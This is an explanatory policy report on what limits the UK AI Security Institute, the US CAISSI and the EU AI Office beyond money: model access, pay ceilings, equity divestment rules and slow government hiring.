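# What limits government AI safety bodies once they have enough money

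## Which government bodies test advanced AI, and when is money not the limit?

Since late 2023, several governments have set up bodies to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. These bodies run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. An evaluation might test whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether it will give useful help to someone making a chemical weapon. Developers, the companies that train and release the models, also run evaluations, but a government that relies on theirs has to trust the results.

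Three bodies matter most here: the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the UK, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the US, and the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A bigger budget is probably the right remedy when the US centre falls short, but it is much less clear that this is true of the other two, because money can't buy some of what they lack.

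### The three main bodies

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it is part of a ministry and was not established by its own law. Its staff test models before release, research the risks and advise ministers. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) credited them with testing more than 30 of the most advanced models. AISI also funds outside research, with over £27 million for more than 60 teams according to *Director AISI*, its job notice from June 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only legislation would change this.

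It is hard to tell which ministry AISI now answers to. By September 2026 the UK had a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, places him there and at the Cabinet Office. The same two departments published Narayan's October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). But on 30 November, the AISI web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still placed the institute in DSIT, though that may just be an old footer. The regular budget figures come from DSIT.

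Some of those figures are annual and others are multi-year totals, and confusing the two makes AISI look several times richer than it is. DSIT gave the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26. In its research spending plans to 2029/30, DSIT set aside £60 million a year for four years, or £240 million in total. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that total from the government's 2025 spending settlement. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The line on AISI gives no period. If the Treasury spread the money evenly over the three years after 2026/27, the annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million.

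The sources also give different staff numbers for AISI. Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives AISI's own count for that August as around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. The June 2026 job notice gives approximately 200, with over 100 technical. If both counts used the same definition, AISI's staff fell by a fifth in ten months, with non-technical staff falling from about 160 to roughly 100 while technical staff grew. But the earlier count may have included contractors or people on loan from elsewhere. Neither source defines "staff", so the newer number is safer to use, and the apparent drop is weak evidence that AISI shrank.

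CAISSI has had three names in under three years. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. Under President Trump it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 it had its present name, which reflects Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) described CAISSI's work as automated tests of general ability, tests for dangerous skills in cyber, chemistry and biology, rapid assessments of Chinese models, and attacks on AI agents to see how easily an outsider can hijack them. CAISSI also chairs a taskforce on national security testing that includes the departments of energy, homeland security and defence. Like AISI, it can advise but not enforce.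 Its access to models depends on voluntary agreements with developers, three of them as of that presentation.

CAISSI does all this on a very small budget. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its UK counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the think tank America First Policy Institute, counted 20 to 30 full-time employees and $30 million in total since the centre's founding in 2024. That total fits roughly $10 million for each of three fiscal years. Mahmood compares it with a UK total of more than $330 million, over ten times as much, but the annual ratio of about eight to one is the fairer measure.

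The EU AI Office is a different kind of body because it has a law to enforce. The Commission launched it in 2024 to carry out much of the EU AI Act, and Transformer put its responsibilities at well over 100, from checking that developers comply with a code of practice to imposing fines. In 2026 the office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. This is the most recent headcount, and it comes from a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Virkkunen added that from August 2026 developers would have to comply with the office's requests for information and, where necessary, for access to their models. The only funding figure available is €46.5 million, which Transformer took from the Center for Future Generations,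 a think tank, without stating a period, so it can't be used as an annual budget.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Science department (DSIT) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Annual budget | £66m (2025/26); £60m planned (2026/27) | Up to $10m (fiscal 2026) | No reliable annual figure |
| Other totals | £240m (2026/27 to 2029/30); £120m extra (announced October 2026) | $30m (2024 to March 2026) | €46.5m (reported autumn 2025) |
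| Staff | About 250 (August 2025); about 200 (June 2026) | 20 to 30 (March 2026) | Over 125 (autumn 2025); over 140 (2026) |
| Powers | Advises | Advises | Enforces the AI Act |

Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada run institutes broadly similar to Britain's. Mahmood gives multi-year totals of $39 million for Singapore's and $36 million for Canada's, but no figure for Japan's or South Korea's. None of the four has been as involved in testing frontier models as AISI, and they appear below only where they help explain the three main bodies.

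### What it means for a limit to bind

A binding constraint is the limit that, if loosened a little, would let a body do more, while loosening the others would not. Imagine a testing body that needs three things for every evaluation: a team, some computing time and a model to test. It has enough teams for 12 evaluations a year and enough computing time for 20, but developers let it see only 5 models. The smallest number sets the total:

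evaluations per year = min(12, 20, 5) = 5

In this example, the body can test only 5 models because developers have given it access to only 5. Doubling the payroll would not change that number, but access to one more model would raise it to 6. Access is the binding constraint, and the body's other resources are not fully used. If developers offered 15 models, the teams could test only 12, and money for salaries would start to matter again.

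In practice, a body's inputs can partly replace one another. A team short of programmers may be able to pay a contractor, so money can sometimes fix what looks like a shortage of people. Rules can also restrict how a body spends its budget. Suppose it has £10 million in hand, but a rule caps salaries below what any good candidate will accept. Another £10 million would not help it hire them, because the cap would still apply. Money is the limit only if an extra pound, spent under the existing rules, would buy more or better testing.

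### Four signs to look for

No government publishes a list of what limits its testers, so observers have to infer it. Unspent budget, funded posts that stay empty, delays that more money would not shorten, and refusals by outside parties would suggest that a testing body has enough money but lacks something else.

Unspent budget would be the most direct evidence that money is not the limit, but it is unknown whether AISI has ever had money it could not use. The overview in DSIT's 2025/26 accounts praises the institute's work but does not say how much of its £66 million was spent. The National Audit Office (2025), which audits government spending for Parliament, reported that DSIT as a whole spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024/25. That gap is eleven times AISI's annual budget, so the departmental total would look much the same whether AISI spent all of its money or half. DSIT's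 spending memorandum for 2026/27 also warned that allocations may change during the year and that ministers may redeploy underspends, so money one directorate does not spend can go to another before the year closes.

There is better evidence of empty posts at the EU AI Office in Brussels. When Transformer reported on the office in autumn 2025, it still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December. Employers normally have the money for a post before they advertise it. The office also planned to add 35 people to its staff of more than 125 by the end of 2025, for a total of about 160. Virkkunen later put the number at "more than 140". Some of that gap may be people who left, and both counts are approximate, but it also suggests that the office had trouble filling posts. Transformer gave low pay as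 one of the reasons, but the Commission's pay scales are rigid, so a larger budget would not by itself have let the office offer more.

Money shortens some delays but not others. A body can cut its wait for computing time by buying more of it. The EU hiring process takes several months, which an expert interviewed by Transformer said is long enough for candidates to take other jobs. Doubling the office's budget would not change the procedure that causes this delay. AISI's director must pass a security check before taking up the post, and AISI could not speed that up by spending more on itself. Extra staff at the office that does the checking might help, but the money for them would have to come from that office's budget.

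The clearest case so far of a limit other than money is outsiders refusing access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount a Politico report from September 2026 that the White House had asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access came back after 17 days. Extra funding did not end the interruption and could not have prevented it, because AISI depends on goodwill for early access to models. AISI could presumably still do research and test models already on the market, so the lack of access limited only one part of its work, though it is the part AISI is best known for.

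### Where money still is the limit

AISI best fits the idea of a testing body with enough money, though even in its case this is an assumption. Before the October announcement, DSIT planned to cut the institute's annual budget by 9%, from £66 million to £60 million, and then hold it there for four years without adjusting for inflation. The Treasury's extra £120 million implies that someone in government thought more money would buy more testing. Governments sometimes fund bodies that cannot use the money, so this is only weak evidence that AISI could have used more. The EU's AI Office was slow to fill its posts, and it may also have had too few of them. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 staff, far more than the Commission proposed.

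Money does limit CAISI. Mahmood lists fifteen tasks that the White House's AI Action Plan gave the centre, on top of six from the commerce secretary. Even with some overlap, that is close to one task for each employee. The centre also doesn't seem to have spare money that it can't turn into staff. Its $10 million budget divided among 20 to 30 people comes to between $330,000 and $500,000 each, while AISI's £60 million divided among 200 comes to £300,000, or about $400,000. The comparison is rough because these sums include computing and, in AISI's case, research grants, but it suggests that CAISI is small because its budget is small.

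Some of its troubles have little to do with money. It has gone without a permanent director for months, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials, a tenth or more of its staff. These are the relevant US events here because a larger appropriation would not have prevented them. Slow output or thin coverage of new models is much weaker evidence of limits other than money, since a staff of 25 would explain either.

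Some members of Congress want to give the centre more money but have not settled how much. For fiscal 2026 Congress appropriated up to $10 million. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet know how much the centre needs. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

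Mahmood's proposal of $50 million to $100 million a year is no better supported. It rests largely on what other countries spend, and nobody seems to have built an estimate from a list of models to test and the people and computing each test would take. Without such a list, it is hard to say how much money would be enough for CAISSI. Hiring might be the next limit, because the bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may employ. Obernolte offered and withdrew a second amendment that would have removed the cap, but he acknowledged that the right number of experts was not clear either. The cap might never matter at $10 million a year, but it could easily become the main constraint at $100 million.

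## How close can government pay come to what AI companies offer?

A pay scale limits what an employer can offer for each job, however large its budget. Suppose a testing body has £290,000 to spare and a ceiling of £145,000 per post. It can hire two people at £145,000 each, but not one person at £290,000, even if that person would contribute more than the other two together. A larger budget lets the body hire more people, but only those who will accept a salary within the scale.

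Pay ceilings differ considerably across the three main bodies, but even the highest, which covers at most 15 people in the US, is less than 60% of what a typical software engineer at an AI company earns.

### The British allowance

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff an ordinary civil service salary plus a "technical allowance" that nearly doubles their pay at the top of the scale. The latest figures come from AISI's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job notice that closed on 30 August 2026. The highest of its five levels pays £145,000, made up of a £74,605 base salary and a £70,395 allowance. AISI can pay the allowance because it has placed these jobs outside the government's standard pay framework for digital and data specialists, on the grounds that they need deep expertise in frontier AI.

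The AI Security Institute's *Software Engineer*, a notice from 2025, has the same five levels and the same totals, but it divides them differently.

| Level | Total pay, both years | Base, 2025 | Base, 2026 | Allowance, 2025 | Allowance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £29,280–£39,280 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £42,505–£52,505 | £37,645–£47,645 |
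| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £49,195–£59,195 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £56,230–£66,230 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £76,230 | £70,395 |

Base pay rose by 8% to 12%, but AISI cut the allowance by the same amount in pounds. Recruits in 2026 were therefore offered the same cash as recruits in 2025, worth slightly less after inflation. Only the pension improved, because AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary and nothing on the allowance. At level 7, the contribution is about £21,600 a year, about £1,700 more than the same rate would have given on the old base.

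Some offers may exceed £145,000, since AISI writes only that "most offers" fall within its pay scale. But the scale doesn't rise with the institute's budget. The £120 million that the Treasury announced in October could pay for many more people at the same rates. Ministers could probably raise those rates without a new law, since AISI is exempt from the standard framework. That would make the British limit easier to raise than the American ones, several of which Congress has written into statute.

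### The offer from Brussels

The EU AI Office seems to have no allowance comparable to AISI's. The European Commission expected to fill about 40 enforcement jobs during 2027, according to *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment call that closed in September. All are for contract agents, who are temporary staff, in two "function groups" that determine their pay. Paralegals enter function group III, while lawyers, operations specialists and technology specialists all enter function group IV, so an expert in attacking AI models is in the same group as a colleague who tracks deadlines and organises meetings.

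General EU staff rules determine the salaries. Transformer found postings at the office in autumn 2025 that paid between $55,000 and $120,000. Those postings covered several kinds of job, and contract agents may not be eligible for the top of the range.

Tax makes the European offer better than it looks. EU staff pay a tax to the EU instead of national income tax on their salaries, and Transformer described their tax obligations as minimal. In London, a salary of £145,000 leaves roughly £89,000 after income tax and national insurance, or $120,000 at the exchange rate Transformer used. An EU employee on $120,000 would take home about the same if they paid no tax at all. Because they do pay some EU tax, their actual take-home pay is somewhat lower, but at the top of the two pay scales the gap in take-home pay is much smaller than the gap in advertised pay.

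The contract is less attractive because it offers less security than a permanent job. It lasts one year at first, and the Commission can extend it to a maximum of six. The call also depends on the EU's 2027 budget, and the Commission can postpone or stop the recruitment.

### The American ceilings

The General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal professionals, had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025. That maximum is tied to one level of the Executive Schedule, a separate scale for senior appointees. That level rose to $197,200 in January 2026, according to *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency.

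Agencies can add bonuses, but a second ceiling limits them. Mahmood explains that an agency can pay an annual bonus of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval. For someone at the General Schedule ceiling of $197,200, a 50% bonus would be $98,600 and would bring total pay to $295,800. But total pay on the General Schedule, including bonuses, may not exceed the top of the Executive Schedule, which was $250,600 in 2025 and is $253,100 in 2026. The largest bonus that person can receive in 2026 is therefore $55,900, or 28% of salary.

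Agencies can pay senior scientists a bit more. The Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, lists maximum basic pay for senior scientific and professional posts of $228,000 at agencies with a certified system for appraising their performance, and $209,600 at agencies without one. Certification also raises the limit on total pay to the Vice President's official salary, which is $292,300 in 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends these posts as one way for CAISSI to pay its senior researchers and team leads, whom it expects to need more than the General Schedule allows.

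The government can also pay a special rate, called "critical position pay", for particular posts. Mahmood argues that OPM could extend it to certain AI roles, which would let their pay exceed the overall ceiling. OPM makes that decision, so a larger CAISI budget would not bring it about.

Finally, NIST, CAISSI's parent agency, has a special hiring power that applies to no other agency. Section 275 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code lets the commerce secretary appoint scientific, engineering and professional staff outside the usual rules on appointment and pay. Their basic pay can be as high as the Vice President's salary. NIST may appoint at most 15 people this way, and CAISSI has to share those posts with NIST's laboratories. The power, enacted in 2022, expires on 9 August 2027, and the section does not specify what would then happen to the pay of experts already in post.

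Members of Congress have proposed two changes to this limit. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill that two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in February, would raise the number from 15 to 30 and extend the power to the end of 2035. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would remove the limit and the expiry date, and give the centre its own power to hire any number of experts. It would also authorise $100 million a year for three years.

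Under the House draft, the section that creates the centre and gives it its own hiring power would lapse three years after enactment, while NIST's general hiring power would become permanent. If the centre survived, CAISSI's experts could presumably move to the general power. Neither proposal would raise the pay ceiling for these experts, so NIST could hire more people at up to $292,300 but still couldn't use this power to offer anyone $400,000.

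### How much of $90 million could 15 posts absorb?

A rough calculation shows where the limit of 15 special posts at NIST would matter. Obernolte's withdrawn amendment included $100 million, Roll Call reported, which is $90 million more than CAISSI's 2026 appropriation. Suppose Congress provided the extra money and NIST gave all 15 posts to CAISSI.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills, has priced a similar kind of expert. CBO's *H.R. 7003, BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails* (2026) covers a bill to let the Commerce Department's export control bureau hire 25 technical experts outside the normal system. CBO expects each to cost about $390,000 a year in salary, benefits and operating expenses. The comparison with NIST is a fair one, because that bill also ties the maximum pay to the Vice President's, according to PolicyRisk's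 *BIS STRENGTH Act*, a summary of it. At that price:

15 × $390,000 = $5.85 million

$5.85 million ÷ $90 million = 6.5%

The share of the increase needed to pay the experts doesn't depend much on the estimated cost per expert. IFP multiplies salaries by 1.8 to cover benefits and overheads. On that basis, 15 experts earning the full $292,300 would cost $7.9 million, or just under 9% of the increase. Thirty experts, as in the Senate bill, would take up 13% at CBO's estimated cost per expert.

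CAISSI would have more than $80 million left to spend on staff within the ordinary pay ceilings. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000, based on a salary of $195,200. It adds 10% to staff costs for other overheads, then adds 10% of that total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. In those proportions, about $69 million of the $90 million would go to staff. After paying for the 15 specially paid experts, CAISSI could hire roughly 180 other people. It would then be about as large as AISI, and each expert could lead a team of 12.

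The 15-post limit would therefore restrict how many senior people a richer CAISSI could hire, but CAISSI could still spend its money. How much the limit matters depends on how many of the 15 posts NIST's laboratories already use. If CAISSI could have only three or four, it would have to recruit most of its team leads at the lower ceilings. Based on the centre's tasks, IFP estimates that a fully equipped centre would need $84 million a year. This supports the $100 million figure better than a comparison with other countries' budgets does, though IFP assumed that nearly every technical post would pay a salary that many candidates would refuse.

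### What developers pay

Some of the best-known figures for AI pay are a poor guide to the pay a government testing body has to compete with. Mahmood repeats a report that Meta offered packages of up to $1.5 billion in 2025. Governments can't match such offers, but they probably don't need to, because a testing body needs dozens of good engineers and scientists more than it needs one celebrated researcher.

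The median is more useful. In March 2026, Mahmood put it at over $500,000 a year for software engineers at AI companies, based on employ
pay reports collected by the website Levels.fyi. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, researchers who have just finished a doctorate often get twice the pay ceiling for most federal workers in total pay, and senior researchers get five times the ceiling or more. At the 2025 ceiling, that is about $390,000 for new doctorates and $976,000 or more for senior researchers.

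| Ceiling | Amount | Share of a $500,000 median |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, top of advertised range (2025) | $120,000, lightly taxed | 24% |
| AISI, level 7 (2026) | £145,000, about $196,000 | 39% |
| US General Schedule, salary (2026) | $197,200 | 39% |
| US senior scientific post, basic pay (2026) | $228,000 | 46% |
| US General Schedule, with bonuses (2026) | $253,100 | 51% |
| NIST special expert, basic pay (2026) | $292,300 | 58% |

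The table compares the most a government can pay with median company pay, so it understates the gap between a typical civil servant and a typical company engineer. But the median is American, and engineers in London or Brussels may have less lucrative alternatives. A good part of company pay also comes as shares, whose value can fall.

If the pay ceilings were abolished, the budget would limit pay again. AISI has over 100 technical staff. Even if all of them already earned £145,000, which they don't, raising 100 of them to $500,000 would cost another £22.5 million a year before pensions, more than a third of the £60 million DSIT had planned for the whole institute. In the US, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, judged in *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) that keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would be "prohibitively expensive" and probably impossible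 under the pay ceilings. Governments could more plausibly pay market rates to a few team leads than to everyone.

### Selling the shares

Many people at AI companies would give up more in shares than in salary if they moved to government. Companies grant shares that employees come to own over several years, and those who leave early usually lose the shares they don't yet own. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that Jacob Coxon gave up his equity when he left Anthropic. Recruits to the US government can face a second loss, because conflict-of-interest rules may require them to sell shares they already own.

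Federal ethics rules bar employees from working on matters that could affect their own financial interests. An employee with such an interest can sell it, stay away from the matter or ask for a waiver. Staying away is practical for an official who owns a few airline shares and rarely deals with aviation, but much less so for someone who tests frontier models and owns part of a company that makes them, since the results could affect the value of that company and its competitors. Most such recruits therefore have to sell. LawAI lists stock options, profit participation units and restricted stock units among the holdings that can cause problems, and shares in a private company may be hard to sell at short notice.

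How much this deters people depends on how long they plan to stay. An engineer who leaves a $500,000-a-year job for two years in government at $197,200 a year gives up about $606,000 in pay, plus any later rise in the value of shares sold to take the job. LawAI argues that selling shares is especially unappealing for a short appointment, and that restrictions on what people may do after leaving government can interfere with their careers long after the appointment ends.

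This complicates one popular answer to the pay problem. Mahmood proposes a reserve of technologists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs, so the government would not need to match their salaries. But someone who still works for a developer has a plainer conflict of interest than someone who has left one, so the reserve might suit other government AI projects better than testing frontier models. LawAI also wants a reserve, for emergencies, and counts the conflict rules among the main barriers to using experts from companies, though it accepts that the rules serve a vital purpose. A tester with a fortune in one company's shares would be hard to trust, and public trust is one reason to have government testers.

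### Do mission and freedom make up the difference?

Defenders of the present arrangements can reply that people don't join a government testing body for the money. In its recruitment notice, AISI first offers influence over how governments handle AI, then access to several models before their release, ample computing power and freedom to pursue research "without product pressure". CAISSI calls itself a startup within government and has offices in San Francisco and Washington.

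There is decent evidence that benefits other than pay attract some people. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, and Jade Leung joined it from OpenAI and went on to advise the prime minister. The EU AI Office recruited Simon Möller from Google. The Federation of American Scientists reports that many top industry researchers have looked for university posts, despite drastically lower salaries, because they want more research freedom. The US Tech Force, OPM's scheme to place cohorts of 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for one or two years, received over 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month after it was announced.

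This evidence doesn't show how many suitable people said no. Only those who accepted are visible, so a list of famous recruits would look much the same whether AISI had persuaded one candidate in two or one in twenty. The Tech Force figure is also weak evidence, because expressing interest takes almost no effort and the scheme covers technical work of all kinds, most of which needs no experience of frontier models. Coxon's departure shows that conviction can matter more than equity, but he left as a whistleblower, not to join a government testing team.

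AI companies also attract people through their mission. Mahmood notes that many leading AI researchers choose an employer for its mission and startup atmosphere, and he thinks federal jobs lack prestige by comparison. A researcher who wants to make AI safer can do that at a developer and be paid several times as much. To win on mission, government has to offer something the companies can't, most obviously independence from them. It can also offer early access to several companies' models, though AISI's promise of that access would have been less convincing to recruits if September's 17-day interruption had lasted longer.

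The reply is strongest for people who were never on company pay. Jan Brauner, the first member of the EU office's safety unit, came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Transformer considered the office's salaries decent by academic standards, and a young academic may well get a pay rise by joining a testing body. The pay ceilings probably keep out more people with long experience inside a developer than academics. If so, public testers are most likely to lack knowledge that people learn only inside a developer, such as how a company trains its largest models and where its own tests tend to fail.

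Keeping people may be harder than attracting them. A few years of testing unreleased models makes an engineer more valuable to developers, but AISI's scale offers little extra pay for that experience. Level 7 is a single salary, only £10,000 above the top of level 6, so anyone who reaches it can't get another rise unless the scale changes. Staff turnover rates would show whether people are leaving, but none of the three bodies seems to publish them. Transformer found at least two people who had moved from the EU AI Office to AISI in 2025, and one, Friederike Grosse-Holz, who had gone from AISI to Brussels. AISI pays more, which fits the first two moves but not the third, though three people are too few to show a pattern.

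In the US, pay does not seem to explain recent departures at the top. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the centre in 2026. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department decided on Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* says Burns had already started the job, and that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. In both accounts, government pay had not deterred him. Fall resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July.

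Candidates willing to accept a federal salary would not have found a more junior opening at CAISSI either. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, a web page last updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams, including those for cyber, chemistry and biology, and the assessment of frontier models, and notes that each is not hiring at this time. CAISSI has a budget of $10 million, so it may simply have no money for more posts. Whatever the reason, higher pay ceilings would not have helped it recruit that autumn.

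## Why does government hiring take so long, and how have some bodies sped it up?

Some candidates who would accept a government salary take another job while they wait to be hired. Official averages have put the wait at about 100 days in both the US and the UK. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment to the UK civil service, says in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) that top AI specialists expect about a week from application to first day. It doesn't explain where the figure comes from, and a week looks short when most people have notice to serve, but a company that took a month would still be much faster than either government.

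Much of the delay comes from steps governments added mainly to stop officials from giving jobs to friends and political allies. AISI got permission to skip open competition for some jobs but kept its tests and interviews.

### From vacancy to first day

Hiring normally starts with permission to fill the post. A manager has to show that the team needs the person and can afford the salary, which guards against overspending and against jobs created for a particular person. A US agency also needs a job analysis, which lists the tasks in the job and the skills they require. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) explains that agencies can often reuse an old analysis, but should write a new one for a job unlike their others. A new body that tests frontier models probably has to write quite a few new ones.

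The agency then advertises the job so that people who know nobody in the office can apply. US federal jobs went largely to political supporters and personal contacts until the Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced competition. Agencies must now post jobs filled by competition on a public website, with the pay, the duties and the basis for rating applicants. According to the Civil Service Commission, a 2010 UK law similarly requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition.

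Next, human resources staff screen the applications. They remove people who are not eligible, for example because of their citizenship, and then people without the right experience. In the US they also rank the remaining applicants, giving preference to military veterans. Ranking makes it harder for a manager to pass over strong applicants for a favourite, provided it measures something relevant, which it often hasn't. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024), 90% of openly competed federal vacancies relied solely on applicants' self-ratings and a résumé check by human resources staff. A good engineer who rated herself modestly could rank below a confident one who had never trained a model. In May 2025 the Trump administration told agencies to stop ranking people this way and to include at least one technical or alternative assessment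 in every competition.

Interviews let managers assess what a form can't show. The employer then makes an offer and checks the candidate's conduct and financial interests to guard against fraud and conflicts of interest. Some posts also need a security clearance, which can add months.

The wait after a candidate accepts an offer is almost as long as the process before it. The Federation of American Scientists splits the US average of 101 days into 55 from the request to hire to the accepted offer, and 46 from acceptance to the first day. Choosing candidates faster would not shorten those 46 days. Part of that time may be notice owed to an old employer, which no reform of government hiring would remove.

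### The official figures

Official figures for time to hire are hard to compare, because governments start and stop the clock at different points.

| | Time to hire | Date | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK departments | 100 days (average) | 2023 audit | Counted from the job advertisement |
| UK, 17 main departments | 25 to 69 days (range of medians) | April to June 2024 | Grades below the senior civil service |
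| US federal government | 101 days (average) | Fiscal 2024 | Request to hire until first day |
| EU permanent officials | 13 months (average) | 2020 audit | The competition, before a department picks anyone |

A change of measure could account for much of the large improvement that the two British rows seem to show since the National Audit Office's *Civil service workforce* (2023), because a few very slow cases raise an average much more than a median. The newer figures come from *Civil Servants* (Gould, 2024), a parliamentary answer for the Cabinet Office, which also gave a range of 20 to 70 days for most senior posts but didn't define the start or end of the process.

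MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported a US federal hiring time of 101 days, based on data from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). OPM has since set a target of under 80 days.

The EU's permanent officials wait longest. They normally enter through competitions run by the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), which puts successful candidates on a reserve list that departments can hire from. The Brussels Times' *'EU should recruit more staff outside the Brussels bubble'* reports that auditors found the competitions took 13 months on average, against EPSO's goal of 10. Some take much longer. The European Court of Auditors (2024) found that a series of IT competitions published in February 2022 finished only in spring 2024, and both ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released in that time. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative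 resolution on organisational mismanagement* (2026) still listed shortening competitions among the year's main challenges.

For a testing body, the working time lost to slow hiring is smaller than these numbers suggest. Suppose a body with 200 staff has to replace 40 of them in a year, and each post stays empty for 100 days instead of 7:

40 × 93 days = 3,720 days, or about 10 posts empty all year

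That is 5% of the staff. The body probably loses more when strong candidates accept other offers in the meantime and it ends up hiring its second or third choice, though nobody seems to have counted how many candidates are lost this way.

### How AISI skipped open competition

AISI asked the Civil Service Commission for help with hiring in 2024. The law lets the Commission "except" an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. AISI's parent department argued that the institute had to start work quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills it needed.

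Exceptions were not new. The Commission considered 442 of them between January and November 2025, according to *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* by its chief executive, Owen (2025). The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* explains that departments can make most temporary appointments of this kind without its approval. They need prior approval for anyone at Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service or above, and for anyone in a lower grade whose salary reaches that band's minimum. AISI's technical allowance can take an engineer's salary over that minimum, so the higher pay that helped AISI compete also meant that it needed the Commission's approval for people who would ordinarily be too junior to require it.

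The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals". It approves a type of job and a way of filling it, and the department can then appoint people who fit without naming them in the application or asking about each one. AISI's conditions covered the kind of role and the selection method, including technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission began with a small number of appointments and monitored how AISI used them. Once AISI had strengthened its processes and improved its reporting, the Commission expanded the pilot and let the department make more exceptions.

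The AI Security Institute (AISI) still examines candidates closely. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, lists a CV, a short statement, one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews for technical jobs. AISI also still advertises many of these jobs. The exception presumably lets it make an offer to a strong candidate as soon as one appears, without formally comparing all the applicants.

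The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 appointments notified between April and October 2025, and 15 of them were at AISI. Those 15 included a head of testing and a chief information security officer, but also several software and research engineers, all on temporary 24-month appointments. The other 18 were people on secondment, such as private lawyers lent to the competition regulator for five to eight months. AISI's total may be higher, since the list leaves out anyone below Pay Band 2.

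The Commission has since extended the approach to other organisations, which it doesn't name. Both it and AISI describe the pilot as a success, but neither says how many days AISI now takes to hire someone. AISI's growth to about 200 people in under three years is better evidence of success, though its pay and nationality rules also helped. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff have to meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship or EU settled status.

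### Slow appointments in Brussels

The EU AI Office can hire only citizens of EU member states, whereas the UK's AISI can hire a French researcher. Applicants to the AI Office also need thorough knowledge of one EU language and satisfactory knowledge of another. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality was very small, and that many of the best had moved to the US or preferred other European cities to Brussels.

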